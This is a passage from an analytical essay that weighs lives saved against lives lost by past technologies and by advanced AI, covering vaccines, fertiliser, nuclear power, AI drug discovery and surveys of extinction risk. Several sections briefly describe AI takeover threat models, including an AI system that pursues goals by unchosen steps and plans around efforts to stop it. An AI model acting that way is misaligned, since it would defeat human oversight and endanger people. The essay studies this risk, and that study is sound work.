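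Shattock and colleagues did not count deaths that vaccines caused. The best-known serious harm comes from the oral polio vaccine, which contains a live, weakened virus. In rare cases it paralyses the child who swallows it, and where few people are immune, the virus can regain its strength and spread. In most years, these two routes together have paralysed between a few hundred and about 1,500 people, most of whom survived. If all vaccines combined had killed 1,000 people a year, which is probably an overestimate, the total over fifty years would be 50,000 and the benefit-to-harm ratio R would still be about 3,000. Vaccines may also change children's resistance to other infections, though this is less settled. Shattock and colleagues left such effects out, and note that this may understate the benefit of the measles vaccine and overstate that of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus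 and pertussis.

### Synthetic fertiliser

The Haber–Bosch process, which German chemists developed shortly before the First World War, combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen to make ammonia. Ammonia is the raw material for nitrogen fertiliser and for most explosives. Some substances are both, including ammonium nitrate, the common fertiliser that blew up in the port of Beirut in 2020.

The Conversation's *Ammonium nitrate and iodine* cites estimates that about half of the increase in world population is due to nitrogen fertiliser. The population has grown from about 1.65 billion in 1900 to about 8.3 billion now, so half of the increase is about 3.3 billion people. Erisman and colleagues (2008) link nitrogen-based explosives to 100–150 million deaths in armed conflicts. That makes 22 to 33 people added for each death, but both the population and death figures need a lot of qualification.

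To estimate how many people fertiliser feeds, researchers usually work out how much of the nitrogen in the world's crops comes from factories, and how many people farmers could feed without it if diets and farmland stayed roughly the same. But without Haber–Bosch, farmers would have ploughed more land, planted more beans and clover, which draw nitrogen from the air, and raised fewer animals on grain. Most of the 3.3 billion would also never have been born, rather than starving, and whether that counts as a loss of lives is an ethical question. So although fertiliser surely prevented a great many deaths from famine, the 3.3 billion figure is not an estimate of how many.

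The figure for deaths is about as large as common estimates of everyone who died in the wars of the twentieth century, including from hunger and disease. Attributing all these deaths to Haber–Bosch assumes that such wars would not have happened without synthetic ammonia, but armies had fought with natural saltpetre for centuries. Erisman and colleagues make a narrower, more defensible claim about the First World War. The war cut Germany off from Chilean saltpetre, synthetic ammonia replaced it, and this may have prevented a quick Allied victory. On that view, the process is responsible for the millions of deaths in the additional years of fighting.

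### Nuclear technology

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, calculated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths from 1971 to 2009, mostly by keeping soot and other pollution out of the air. Using the same method, they estimated that it caused 4,900 deaths, so R, the ratio of lives saved to lives lost, is about 370.

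Their counterfactual is a world that burned fossil fuels instead. They assumed that coal plants would have replaced the reactors that ran most of the time, and gas plants the rest, which works out at 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas. Each terawatt-hour of electricity from coal costs 28.67 lives in their sources, gas 2.82 and nuclear power 0.074. The deaths prevented per terawatt-hour are therefore

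0.95 × 28.67 + 0.05 × 2.82 − 0.074 ≈ 27.3.

Their figure of 4,900 deaths implies about 66,000 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity. Multiplying that by the deaths avoided per terawatt-hour gives 1.8 million, close to the total they calculated country by country.

The result depends mostly on coal. If gas had replaced all the reactors, the estimate would be only about 180,000 deaths prevented, and R would be 37. The death rate for coal is uncertain by a factor of four in either direction, and World Nuclear News' *Life-saving case for nuclear* puts the upper estimate at over 7.5 million lives saved. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues disputed both the assumed replacement for nuclear power and the coal figures. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* that they had never presumed nuclear power to be the only major alternative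 to fossil fuels, and that they had reported averages with ranges, not the worst estimates for coal.

The figure for deaths caused is more likely too high than too low. A United Nations scientific committee conclusively attributed 43 deaths up to 2006 to radiation from the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Kharecha and Hansen, whose figure is much larger, include workplace accidents and assume that even very small doses of radiation cause some cancers.

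They left out weapons because they saw no meaningful way to quantify the deaths that could result from the spread of weapons-grade material. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945. Counting these deaths lowers R from 370 to between 9 and 16, or to about 1 if gas is the alternative to nuclear power. This toll also needs a counterfactual, since American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945 without nuclear weapons, and historians still dispute how much longer the war would have lasted without the two bombs.

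The risk of nuclear war matters more than any of this. Kharecha and Hansen estimated that nuclear power prevented 76,000 deaths a year from 2000 to 2009. A 1-in-13,000 annual chance of a war that killed a billion people would cancel that benefit in expectation. Eighty-one years without such a war are too few to show that the risk is so low. Under the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to driverless cars, they rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only an annual probability above 3.6 per cent, nearly 500 times higher. But nuclear weapons may have deterred a third world war. The second killed 70 million people or more, so preventing a single war of that size would save more lives than nuclear technology has taken so far.

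The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. This makes it hard to treat reactors and bombs as separate technologies, so deciding what to count as "nuclear technology" is itself a reference class problem.

| Technology | Benefit | Harm | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines, 1974–2024 | 154 million deaths prevented | Probably under 50,000 deaths | Over 3,000 |
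| Synthetic fertiliser | About 3.3 billion people fed | 100–150 million war deaths, if all count | 22–33, in mismatched units |
| Nuclear power, 1971–2009 | 1.84 million deaths prevented | 4,900 deaths | About 370 |
| Nuclear power and the 1945 bombings | 1.84 million deaths prevented | 115,000–215,000 deaths | 9–16 |
| The same, with nuclear war and deterrence | Unknown | Unknown | Could be far above or below 1 |

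### The dispute over Covid-19 vaccines

Good data do not guarantee a good estimate of lives saved, though separate estimates for childhood vaccines agree fairly well. *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* (Li, Mukandavire and colleagues, 2021) estimated that vaccines prevented 37 million deaths in poorer countries from 2000 to 2019. *Lives saved with vaccination for 10 pathogens across 112 countries* (Toor and colleagues, 2021) estimated 50 million for the same diseases and years. The second paper covered 14 more countries and included deaths that each vaccination would prevent later, so some difference is expected.

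The gap between estimates is much wider for Covid-19 vaccines, although few medical products have generated so much data. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths between December 2020 and December 2021, or 19.8 million if all deaths above the normal level are counted as part of the pandemic's toll. *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination during 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that appeared in a journal in 2025, put the number at 2.5 million over nearly four years. Its estimate for the months before the Omicron variant, which roughly match Watson's period, is 1.1 million. Watson's two estimates are 13 and 18 times that figure.

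Much of the difference comes from how many people would have caught the virus without vaccines. Watson and colleagues inferred how fast it was spreading in each country, given what people and governments were doing at the time, and then simulated the epidemic with the same transmission rates but no vaccines. Many countries had lifted restrictions because their people had vaccines. In the simulation, they lift them anyway and don't bring back measures such as school closures as deaths climb to 31.4 million. Watson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they could not predict how governments would have reacted.

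Instead of simulating the epidemic, Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied four numbers for each age group: the number of people vaccinated before they caught the virus, the share of them who would otherwise have been infected, the share of infections that kill, and the share of those deaths that vaccines prevent. For the period before Omicron, they set the share infected at 20 per cent. For people over 70 living at home, they assumed that 1.8 per cent of infections were fatal and that vaccines prevented 75 per cent of deaths, which gives a little over half a million lives saved in that group. Raising the share infected from 20 to 40 per cent doubles the result. They believe that Watson's group set both the fatality rate and the protection from vaccines too high. Their own estimate also leaves out deaths prevented because vaccinated people infected fewer others, which make up about a fifth of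 Watson's 19.8 million.

Watson's higher figure looks too high, since people would have behaved differently if millions more had been dying. The lower estimate, 2.5 million lives saved worldwide, conflicts with two regional studies that Ioannidis and colleagues themselves cite. One credits the vaccines with saving 1.6 million lives in 34 European countries and territories, and the other credits them with saving 1.2 million in Latin America and the Caribbean, for a total of 2.8 million in those two regions alone.

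Watson's estimate of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccines ranges from 19.1 to 20.4 million and Ioannidis's from 1.4 to 4.0 million, so the two are far from overlapping. These ranges cover the uncertainty within each model but leave out most of the uncertainty about how many people would have died without the vaccines. Estimates for AI have the same weakness, and they are not based on anything comparable to the record of billions of vaccine doses.

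But the dispute doesn't change the main conclusion. Ioannidis and colleagues roughly estimate that the vaccines killed 20,000 people, including 15,000 very frail nursing home residents. R is about 125 using their count of lives saved and nearly 1,000 using Watson's higher one. Counting life-years instead of lives makes more difference. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that Covid-19 vaccines saved about six life-years for each death prevented, compared with 58 for childhood vaccines, because they mostly saved old people in poor health.

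### From past technologies to AI

The economist Michael Strain made the general argument in a 2023 column for Project Syndicate. AI, he wrote, will improve human welfare as earlier general-purpose technologies did, by which he means things like electricity, modern transport and the internet, which change nearly every part of an economy. Applied to lives, the argument runs:

1. General-purpose technologies have saved far more lives than they cost.
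2. AI is a technology of the same kind.
3. A new technology of that kind will probably have a similar balance of lives saved and lost.
4. So AI will probably save far more lives than it costs.

The historical claim is strong. Strain reports that 43 per cent of children died before the age of five in 1800, and 4 per cent in 2017. With about 130 million births a year, the difference is about 50 million child deaths a year. Two or three years of lower child mortality therefore offset all the war deaths that Erisman and colleagues attribute to explosives. Strain credits technology as a whole, and some of the credit belongs to schools and honestly run water boards, but even a quarter of the difference is more than 12 million deaths avoided a year.

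The benefits of a technology have not always far exceeded its harms. Ocean-going ships carried smallpox and measles to the Americas. By some estimates, these diseases, along with war and forced labour, had killed more than 50 million people there by 1600, around a tenth of humanity. Ships later brought food and medicine to billions of people, but these benefits came too late for those who died in the sixteenth century.

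It is harder to say whether AI belongs in the class, though its range of uses fits. Matthew Barnett compares pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, because he expects AI to drive most economic growth soon. One objection is that electricity could not have wiped out humanity. Barnett grants that human extinction is technically a new risk, but denies that the end of the world is. He argues that a band of hunter-gatherers saw their own people and way of life as the world, and that farming destroyed it through war, slavery and population replacement, even though the wider world went on. Barnett thinks humanity may one day look similarly small beside the digital minds that AI creates. He predicts that people will live in peace with these minds, and he would regard violence as a terrible tragedy, but he holds that the outcome matters for the digital minds too.

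This is a serious argument about what is valuable, but it gives little support to the claim about lives saved and lost. If AI killed everyone, eight billion people would die, however many digital minds came afterwards. The hunter-gatherer precedent also counts against optimism, because farming harmed the peoples who disappeared and brought them no lasting benefits. If AI poses a similar risk, that risk is very large, even though it is not unique.

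Past technologies may also be a biased guide to the next one, because people call a technology "general-purpose" after it has succeeded and spread. Leaded petrol and asbestos were once widely used too, but they rarely appear beside electricity because governments restricted them once the damage was clear. A list of technologies that people chose to keep will naturally look good. This objection is weaker than it seems, because the abandoned technologies did not kill on the huge scale needed to offset 50 million children saved a year. The objection also assumes that people can abandon a technology after seeing what it does.

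That assumption fails for a technology that could kill everyone. Imagine a thousand planets whose inhabitants all invent a machine with a 50 per cent chance of destroying them. The inhabitants of about 500 planets survive, and their historians can truthfully write that no invention has ever wiped out their species. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, historians on about 999 planets could write the same sentence. That fact alone therefore gives them little reason to believe their machine was safe. No historical record can include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. The only technologies so far with that capacity are nuclear weapons and perhaps research on dangerous pathogens.

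Since 1800 no war, accident or epidemic has killed even a tenth of humanity, although the technologies available have become far more powerful. A disaster of that size would have left survivors to record it. If extreme dangers usually come with smaller ones, the absence of such disasters is real evidence for optimism. It is much weaker evidence about a danger that could go from small accidents to extinction without intermediate disasters.

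Critics also object that no past technology acted on its own. Soldiers fired the shells that Haber–Bosch made possible, and they stop firing when their governments make peace. Almost nobody has wanted to kill everyone, so human motives have limited how much harm weapons do. An AI system that pursues a goal through steps nobody chose might not have that limit. The objection is slightly overstated, since the weakened polio virus in the oral vaccine also spreads without anyone directing it. But a virus can't plan around a vaccination campaign, while a sufficiently capable AI system might plan around efforts to stop it.

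### A more capable species

People who fear AI often compare it instead to cases in which a more capable species met a less capable one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019), because the survival of gorillas now depends on what humans decide. Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. The moa, giant flightless birds of New Zealand, died out within about two centuries of people's arrival.

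The examples of species displaced by more capable ones also have a selection problem, because people who look for displaced species find extinct ones. Of more than 6,000 species of mammals, fewer than a hundred, or between 1 and 2 per cent, have died out since 1500, although humans were more capable than all of them. Rats and crows do well in cities, and there are more than 20 billion chickens, though few people would want to live as chickens do. But all the other human species, our closest relatives, are extinct. It is unclear whether humans would be more like mammals in general or the other human species in relation to AI.

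The counterfactuals are uncertain here too. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups through large climate swings, and might have died out even without modern humans. They also interbred with modern humans, so some of their genes survive in most people alive today. The species that humans displaced had usually competed with them for food or land, or been hunted for food. AI systems have no reason to hunt people for food, but they need electricity and chips, which gives them some reason to compete with people for land and energy.

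The greatest difference is that gorillas did not build humans, so they could not test early versions, choose what to teach them or refuse to switch on the next one. Developers can do all of this with AI, and how much it helps depends on how well they can detect a dangerous system before it is too capable to control. The displaced species also gained nothing comparable to a cure for cancer, so this class can't be used to estimate the benefit side of R. It does show that a capable newcomer can destroy others without hating them, since humans wiped out many species simply because they were in the way.

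Someone who is unsure which class fits AI better can average over them. Suppose that past technologies imply no risk of extinction and that displaced species imply a 50 per cent risk, a figure invented for illustration. Giving the technologies 90 per cent of the weight and the species 10 per cent produces an extinction probability of 5 per cent, which limits R, counted in lives, to 19. For R to reach 100, the species can have no more than about 2 per cent of the weight. The good record of past technologies can therefore support a ratio that high only for people who are almost certain that AI belongs in the same class, or who have other evidence that it is safe.

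## Estimating the lives that advanced AI could save

Past technologies can only hint at how many lives advanced AI might save. A more direct estimate of the benefit, B, multiplies four numbers:

B = D × s × T × r.

The number of deaths AI could postpone, B, is D × s × T × r. D is the number of people who die each year, s is the share of those deaths that AI-made medicine could postpone, T is the number of years by which AI brings the cures forward, and r is the share of people the cures reach. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If AI leads to cures that postpone 30 per cent of deaths, arrive ten years before human researchers would have found them, and reach everyone, then B is 62 million × 0.3 × 10 × 1, or about 186 million postponed deaths.

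The formula includes T because human researchers would have found many of these cures later anyway. Faster research could have saved members of Dario Amodei's family who, he said in *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), died of diseases that were cured a few years later.

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the result, so the ones that matter most are those that could differ most from the example. D is known to within a few per cent. The example assumes perfect delivery, so changing r can only lower the result. s can rise from 30 to at most 100 per cent. T has no such upper limit, and the largest estimates depend on it.

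### Decades of biology in a few years

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is the best-known case for a large T. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that such AI would make the next 50–100 years of biological progress in 5–10 years.

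Amodei starts from the claim that about one major discovery a year, usually a new method such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that discovery is limited more by talent than by luck or laboratory time. Many of the discoveries could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on each other, millions of capable AI researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei limits his estimate to a tenfold acceleration because experiments take time and some must follow others. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into one year.

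If research goes ten times as fast, a cure that was t years away arrives in t/10 years, so T is 0.9t. For example, a cure that was 20 years away comes 18 years early. If the cures would otherwise have arrived evenly over the next hundred years, T averages 45 years and the 186 million in the example becomes 837 million.

CRISPR is good evidence that a missing idea can hold biology back for decades, but Amodei chose the example with hindsight. There is no matching list of ideas that came early but couldn't be used until microscopes improved. Turning a discovery into a cure also takes a long time. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place, but regulators didn't approve the first treatment based on it until late 2023.

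Joel Thayer writes in Townhall that Americans are entitled to ask which diseases have been cured in the two years since Amodei's essay. They are, but it is too early for the prediction to have failed, because its 5–10 years begin only when AI as capable as Amodei describes exists. He wrote in 2024 that, on an aggressive timetable, the cures could arrive in 7–12 years, or between 2031 and 2036. His statement of September 2026 gave most major diseases another 5–10 years, which implies the same dates, so the forecast has not slipped.

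### Ageing and the share of deaths

Amodei expects reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer deaths, and the prevention of Alzheimer's. The figure of 30 per cent of deaths looks cautious by comparison. He admits that he didn't use a rigorous method to make these forecasts, and the one for cancer goes beyond the trend he cites to support it. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, they would fall by 87 per cent in a hundred years, and a 95 per cent fall would take almost 150 years.

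Curing diseases one at a time also has a limited effect on how long old people live. By the usual estimates, a cure for all cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy, because many of the patients would soon die of something else. A treatment that slowed ageing would lower the risk of most of these diseases at once. If it worked well enough to postpone all deaths except those from accidents, violence and suicide, s would be around 90 per cent, and the example would give 558 million lives saved.

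The essay predicts that human lifespans could double to about 150 years, far short of the 1,400 in Bostrom's most optimistic case. Amodei's evidence is that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50 per cent, that some turtles live 200 years, and that human life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century. He repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2025, on the condition that "we really get this AI stuff right", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

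The strongest of these arguments rests on the rat experiments, and the weakest on the rise in life expectancy during the twentieth century. Most of that rise came from saving children, as Amodei acknowledges, and people who had already reached old age gained much less. The rat experiments show that drugs can slow ageing in a mammal, but a rat lives for about three years, and the same experiment in people takes decades. Amodei concedes that we might double the human lifespan within ten years and not yet know it. He thinks the most important missing tool is a reliable measure of how fast a person is ageing, which would let researchers test a drug without waiting for the participants to die.

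### Slow experiments and slow trials

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, the science writer Niko McCarty replied to Amodei that many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical rather than computational. Human cells divide about once a day, and copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week. Scientists have to test whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium, because they can't reliably predict it. When scientists deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40 per cent died as newborns and the rest seemed entirely normal. More intelligence helps little if nobody has collected the data needed to explain such a result.

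Amodei accepts most of this. He replies that the AI he has in mind is a virtual biologist that also designs experiments, directs laboratory robots and invents better instruments, not just the data-analysis tool that people wrongly picture. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, as saying that his laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was spoiling an experiment. To find the problem, a robot would have had to notice an oily film in the dish. This is a good reason to expect slow progress at first, but a weaker reason to think robots will never be able to detect such problems.

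Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mostly because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the size of the drug's effect, so a trial of a drug with five times the effect needs about one twenty-fifth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 in nine months, and he thinks about a year from start to finish could be enough for other drugs that work very well.

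This is convincing for an infection that thousands of people in a trial might catch within weeks. But to find out whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait until some of the untreated participants develop it, and a more effective drug doesn't make that happen any sooner.

Amodei gives the obstacle more weight in a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory pipeline, and that without reform AI will "jam or overload" the system. He wants regulators to prepare to accept computer predictions of toxicity, and to let records of past patients replace part of the placebo group. He also suggests more use of surrogate endpoints, such as a blood test that stands in for survival. Surrogates would save the most time in diseases of old age, but they raise the same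 problem as cancer screening, where a better intermediate result does not always mean a longer life.

### AI-designed drugs so far

Drugs already in trials give some idea of T for less capable AI. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had fully approved no drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. In two large trials, 69–71 per cent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11–13 per cent on placebo. The FDA's decision is due in early 2027. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics simulations, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Psoriasis kills few people, so an approval would add little to B.

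Rentosertib could save more lives, because it treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. Researchers used AI to find both the protein it targets and the molecule itself. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. A trial with about 320 patients began in September 2026, and its main results are due in October 2029. Other AI-discovered candidates have failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS, which did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

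Success rates by phase are more informative than the results of single drugs. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work, and Phase 3 tests whether it works in hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA's rules of thumb are that 70 per cent of drugs pass the first phase, 33 per cent of those pass the second, and 25–30 per cent of the remainder pass the third, so 6–7 per cent pass all three.

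AI seems to help mainly in Phase 1. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, gives a Phase 1 success rate of 75 per cent for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, well above the rate for other programmes at similar companies. The two groups did equally well in Phase 2, and too few drugs had completed Phase 3 to compare. A 2024 analysis by the consultancy BCG, cited by IntuitionLabs, found success rates of 80–90 per cent in Phase 1 and about 40 per cent in Phase 2, where the industry's historical average is similar. All these samples are small. The data firm PitchBook counted only ten completed trials by AI-focused companies, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*.

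A plausible explanation is that Phase 1 screens out bad molecules, and Phase 2 wrong ideas about what causes a disease. In most of the programmes Roland describes, AI designed a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. Amodei's forecast depends on AI also getting better at the biology, and Phase 2 results don't yet show that. The results are still mildly encouraging, because if AI had only helped weak drugs pass Phase 1, more of them would have failed in Phase 2. Across the industry, success rates have not changed, and development times in 2025 were as long as at any point in the past decade.

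The Goldman Sachs report *Byte-ology*, summarised in *Must AI cure cancer?*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, gives somewhat more optimistic figures. It estimated an overall success rate of about 10 per cent for roughly 100 drug candidates that AI had played a central role in discovering, designing or selecting, compared with 6 per cent historically. It also estimated that AI could shorten drug development by about three years and cut its cost by 25–30 per cent.

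No AI drug has been approved, so the 10 per cent must be a projection. Multiplying BCG's success rates for the first two phases by the FDA's usual rate for the third gives 8–11 per cent, so one can reach a figure of that size just by assuming that AI drugs will do as well as others in Phase 3. Goldman's sample also includes existing drugs that AI matched to new diseases, and these may pass Phase 1 more often because doctors already know how safe they are. Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in Drug Discovery* (2023) puts the usual chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval at 9–14 per cent, and against that baseline 10 per cent would be no improvement.

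Three years is a reasonable value of T for drugs that human researchers were about to find anyway, and it reduces the estimate from 186 million to 56 million. If development normally takes 10–15 years, and trials and regulatory review take seven or eight of those, even instant discovery would save only two to eight years. A T of 45 years requires cures that nobody would otherwise have found for decades.

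### Delivery

Amodei is optimistic that new treatments will reach people. He writes that biomedicine is unusual in that drugs are cumbersome to develop but people generally use them once they exist. One test of this claim is whether cheap cures that already exist reach the people who need them.

Antibiotics have cured tuberculosis since the middle of the twentieth century. The World Health Organization estimates that 10.8 million people fell ill with it in 2023 and 1.25 million died. Without treatment, about half, or 5.4 million, would have died, so treatment prevented roughly 77 per cent of those deaths. HIV drugs reach about 31 million of the 40 million people with the virus. Oral rehydration salts cost well under a dollar and prevent most deaths from diarrhoea, but according to Unicef fewer than half of the children who need them get them. Tuberculosis, malaria and childhood diarrhoea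 together still kill more than two million people a year, almost 4 per cent of all deaths.

These cases suggest an r of between 0.5 and 0.8 for cheap treatments many years after their discovery. In the first years, r is much lower. Effective combinations of HIV drugs existed from 1996, but at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 of the six million people who needed them in poorer countries were getting them. An expensive gene therapy could take even longer to reach the people who need it.

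If a cure spreads slowly at first, the benefit of finding it sooner is delayed but not reduced. Suppose a cure always takes ten years to reach 77 per cent of patients, whoever discovers it. If AI finds it ten years sooner, every stage of its spread also comes ten years sooner, and the total is 77 per cent of 186 million, or 143 million postponed deaths. If coverage grows steadily, half of those deaths fall in the first decade after the discovery and half in the second. The total is below 186 million because the cure never reaches the other 23 per cent of patients.

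Amodei also expects AI to improve delivery, through better logistics and better models of how epidemics spread. He points out that health campaigns eradicated smallpox and have nearly eradicated polio and guinea worm. He is less sure that AI can overcome corruption, weak institutions or people's refusal of treatments they distrust. Even if AI only got existing cures for tuberculosis, malaria and diarrhoea to everyone who needs them, it could postpone about 20 million deaths in ten years.

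### What the estimate means for R

The table combines the values above. Its last column gives the probability of extinction at which expected lives lost would equal expected lives saved, counting extinction as the loss of everyone now alive.

Deaths postponed under different assumptions (own arithmetic, with 62 million deaths a year and 8.3 billion people alive):

| Case | Share of deaths, s | Years forward, T | Reach, r | Deaths postponed | Extinction probability at which R = 1 |
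|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious on everything | 5% | 3 | 50% | 5 million | 0.06% |
| Faster development only | 30% | 3 | 100% | 56 million | 0.7% |
| Delivery as for tuberculosis | 30% | 10 | 77% | 143 million | 1.7% |
| The example | 30% | 10 | 100% | 186 million | 2.2% |
| Ageing treated | 90% | 10 | 100% | 558 million | 6.3% |
| A century of biology in ten years | 30% | 45 | 100% | 837 million | 9.2% |
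| Both, delivered as for tuberculosis | 90% | 45 | 77% | 1.9 billion | 19% |

Between the first row and the last, s changes by a factor of 18, T by a factor of 15 and r by a factor of only 1.5. The values of s and T also tend to rise together, because a treatment for ageing would postpone the most deaths and would probably take human researchers the longest to find. The rows with a T of 45 are rougher than the others because they hold deaths at 62 million a year for a century, although the number will rise as the world's population ages. They also include people not yet born, and may count someone twice if medicine saves them twice.

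Bringing cures forward by a limited number of years gives a much smaller R than saving everyone. At the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent chance of extinction, R is about 260 if AI saves everybody it does not kill, about 6 if it saves the 186 million in the example, and still only about 61 if it saves the 1.9 billion. For R to reach 100 in the example, the extinction probability must be about 0.02 per cent or lower. Counting life-years would narrow the gap if the treatments added many decades and widen it if they added only a few years.

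### Pandemics, nuclear war and other catastrophes

These figures exclude disasters that AI might prevent. McAleese (2022) considers this possibility in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics and 1 in 30 from engineered ones. Adding his two broad categories for other and unforeseen dangers of human origin to the risk from engineered pandemics gives about 8 per cent, close to the 10 per cent he gives for AI. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, 8 per cent would mean about 700 million expected deaths. An AI that removed these dangers would save several times as many expected lives as the cures in the example.

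McAleese distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a single transition such as the invention of a dangerous technology. Asteroids and nuclear war are state risks. By Ord's figures, state risks add only about 0.003 percentage points a year, so they give little reason to hurry AI development. McAleese guesses that an extra year of safety research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point, over 300 times as much. Even if that guess is a hundred times too high, the extra year would still lower the risk from AI by more than state risks add.

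Step risks are a better argument for developing AI quickly. A safe superintelligence built before engineered pathogens become easy to make could protect people from them. Otherwise, humanity would have to survive the pathogens without its help and then face the risk from AI as well. Ord's 8 per cent, spread evenly over a century, is about 0.08 percentage points a year. This is still well below McAleese's guess of one point, though the danger could be concentrated in a few decades. McAleese would prefer to change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones, which would not require rushing AI.

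The argument also depends on the assumption that a safe superintelligence could eliminate the other risks. That is more plausible for pandemics than for war, because faster vaccines help every country, whereas both sides in a war can use AI. Amodei expects AI to do a great deal for medicine but sees no strong reason to think that it will favour peace in the same way. AI could raise the risk of war if one government feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. It could also raise the risk of pandemics by helping someone build dangerous pathogens.

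Nobody can count the wars that AI prevents. If the annual risk of a nuclear catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, as Ord's figure implies, the historical record is far too short to show whether AI has halved it. Smaller contributions are easier to measure, such as a reduction in the number of days a laboratory needs to design a vaccine against a new virus. Estimates of the deaths that Covid-19 vaccines prevented in roughly their first year range from 1.1 million to 19.8 million. If these estimates are any guide, having vaccines three months sooner in a similar pandemic might save between a few hundred thousand and several million people.

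## Estimating the lives that advanced AI could cost

The usual estimate of the harm is the probability p that AI kills everyone, multiplied by the number of people alive. With about 8.3 billion people, each percentage point of p adds about 83 million expected deaths.

Nearly all the uncertainty is in p. Much of the gap between published estimates of p reflects real disagreement, but some arises because people answered different questions.

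### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method that she has led every round. In December 2024 her team invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a tenth replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The results appeared in September 2026.

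The main question was how likely it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent. According to figures reproduced by the commentator Richard Hanania, a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything, so outsiders have no consensus to defer to.

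The previous round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the same question. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, with the middle 90 per cent of answers between 0 and 70 per cent. The median doubled to 10 per cent in a year, while the mean rose by about an eighth. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when a few respondents change their minds.

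Worried researchers may be more likely to reply to the survey. Grace and colleagues found in 2023 that most groups responded at similar rates, but the worried people within each group could still have replied more often. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the team sampled from. The answers are also almost two years old.

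The wording of the question also affects the estimates. In 2023, the median was 5 per cent, but it rose to 10 per cent in a version that named humans' inability to control AI as the cause. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so individual respondents weren't necessarily inconsistent, but naming a cause apparently made the outcome seem more likely. Adding a deadline of 100 years left the median at 5 per cent, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*.

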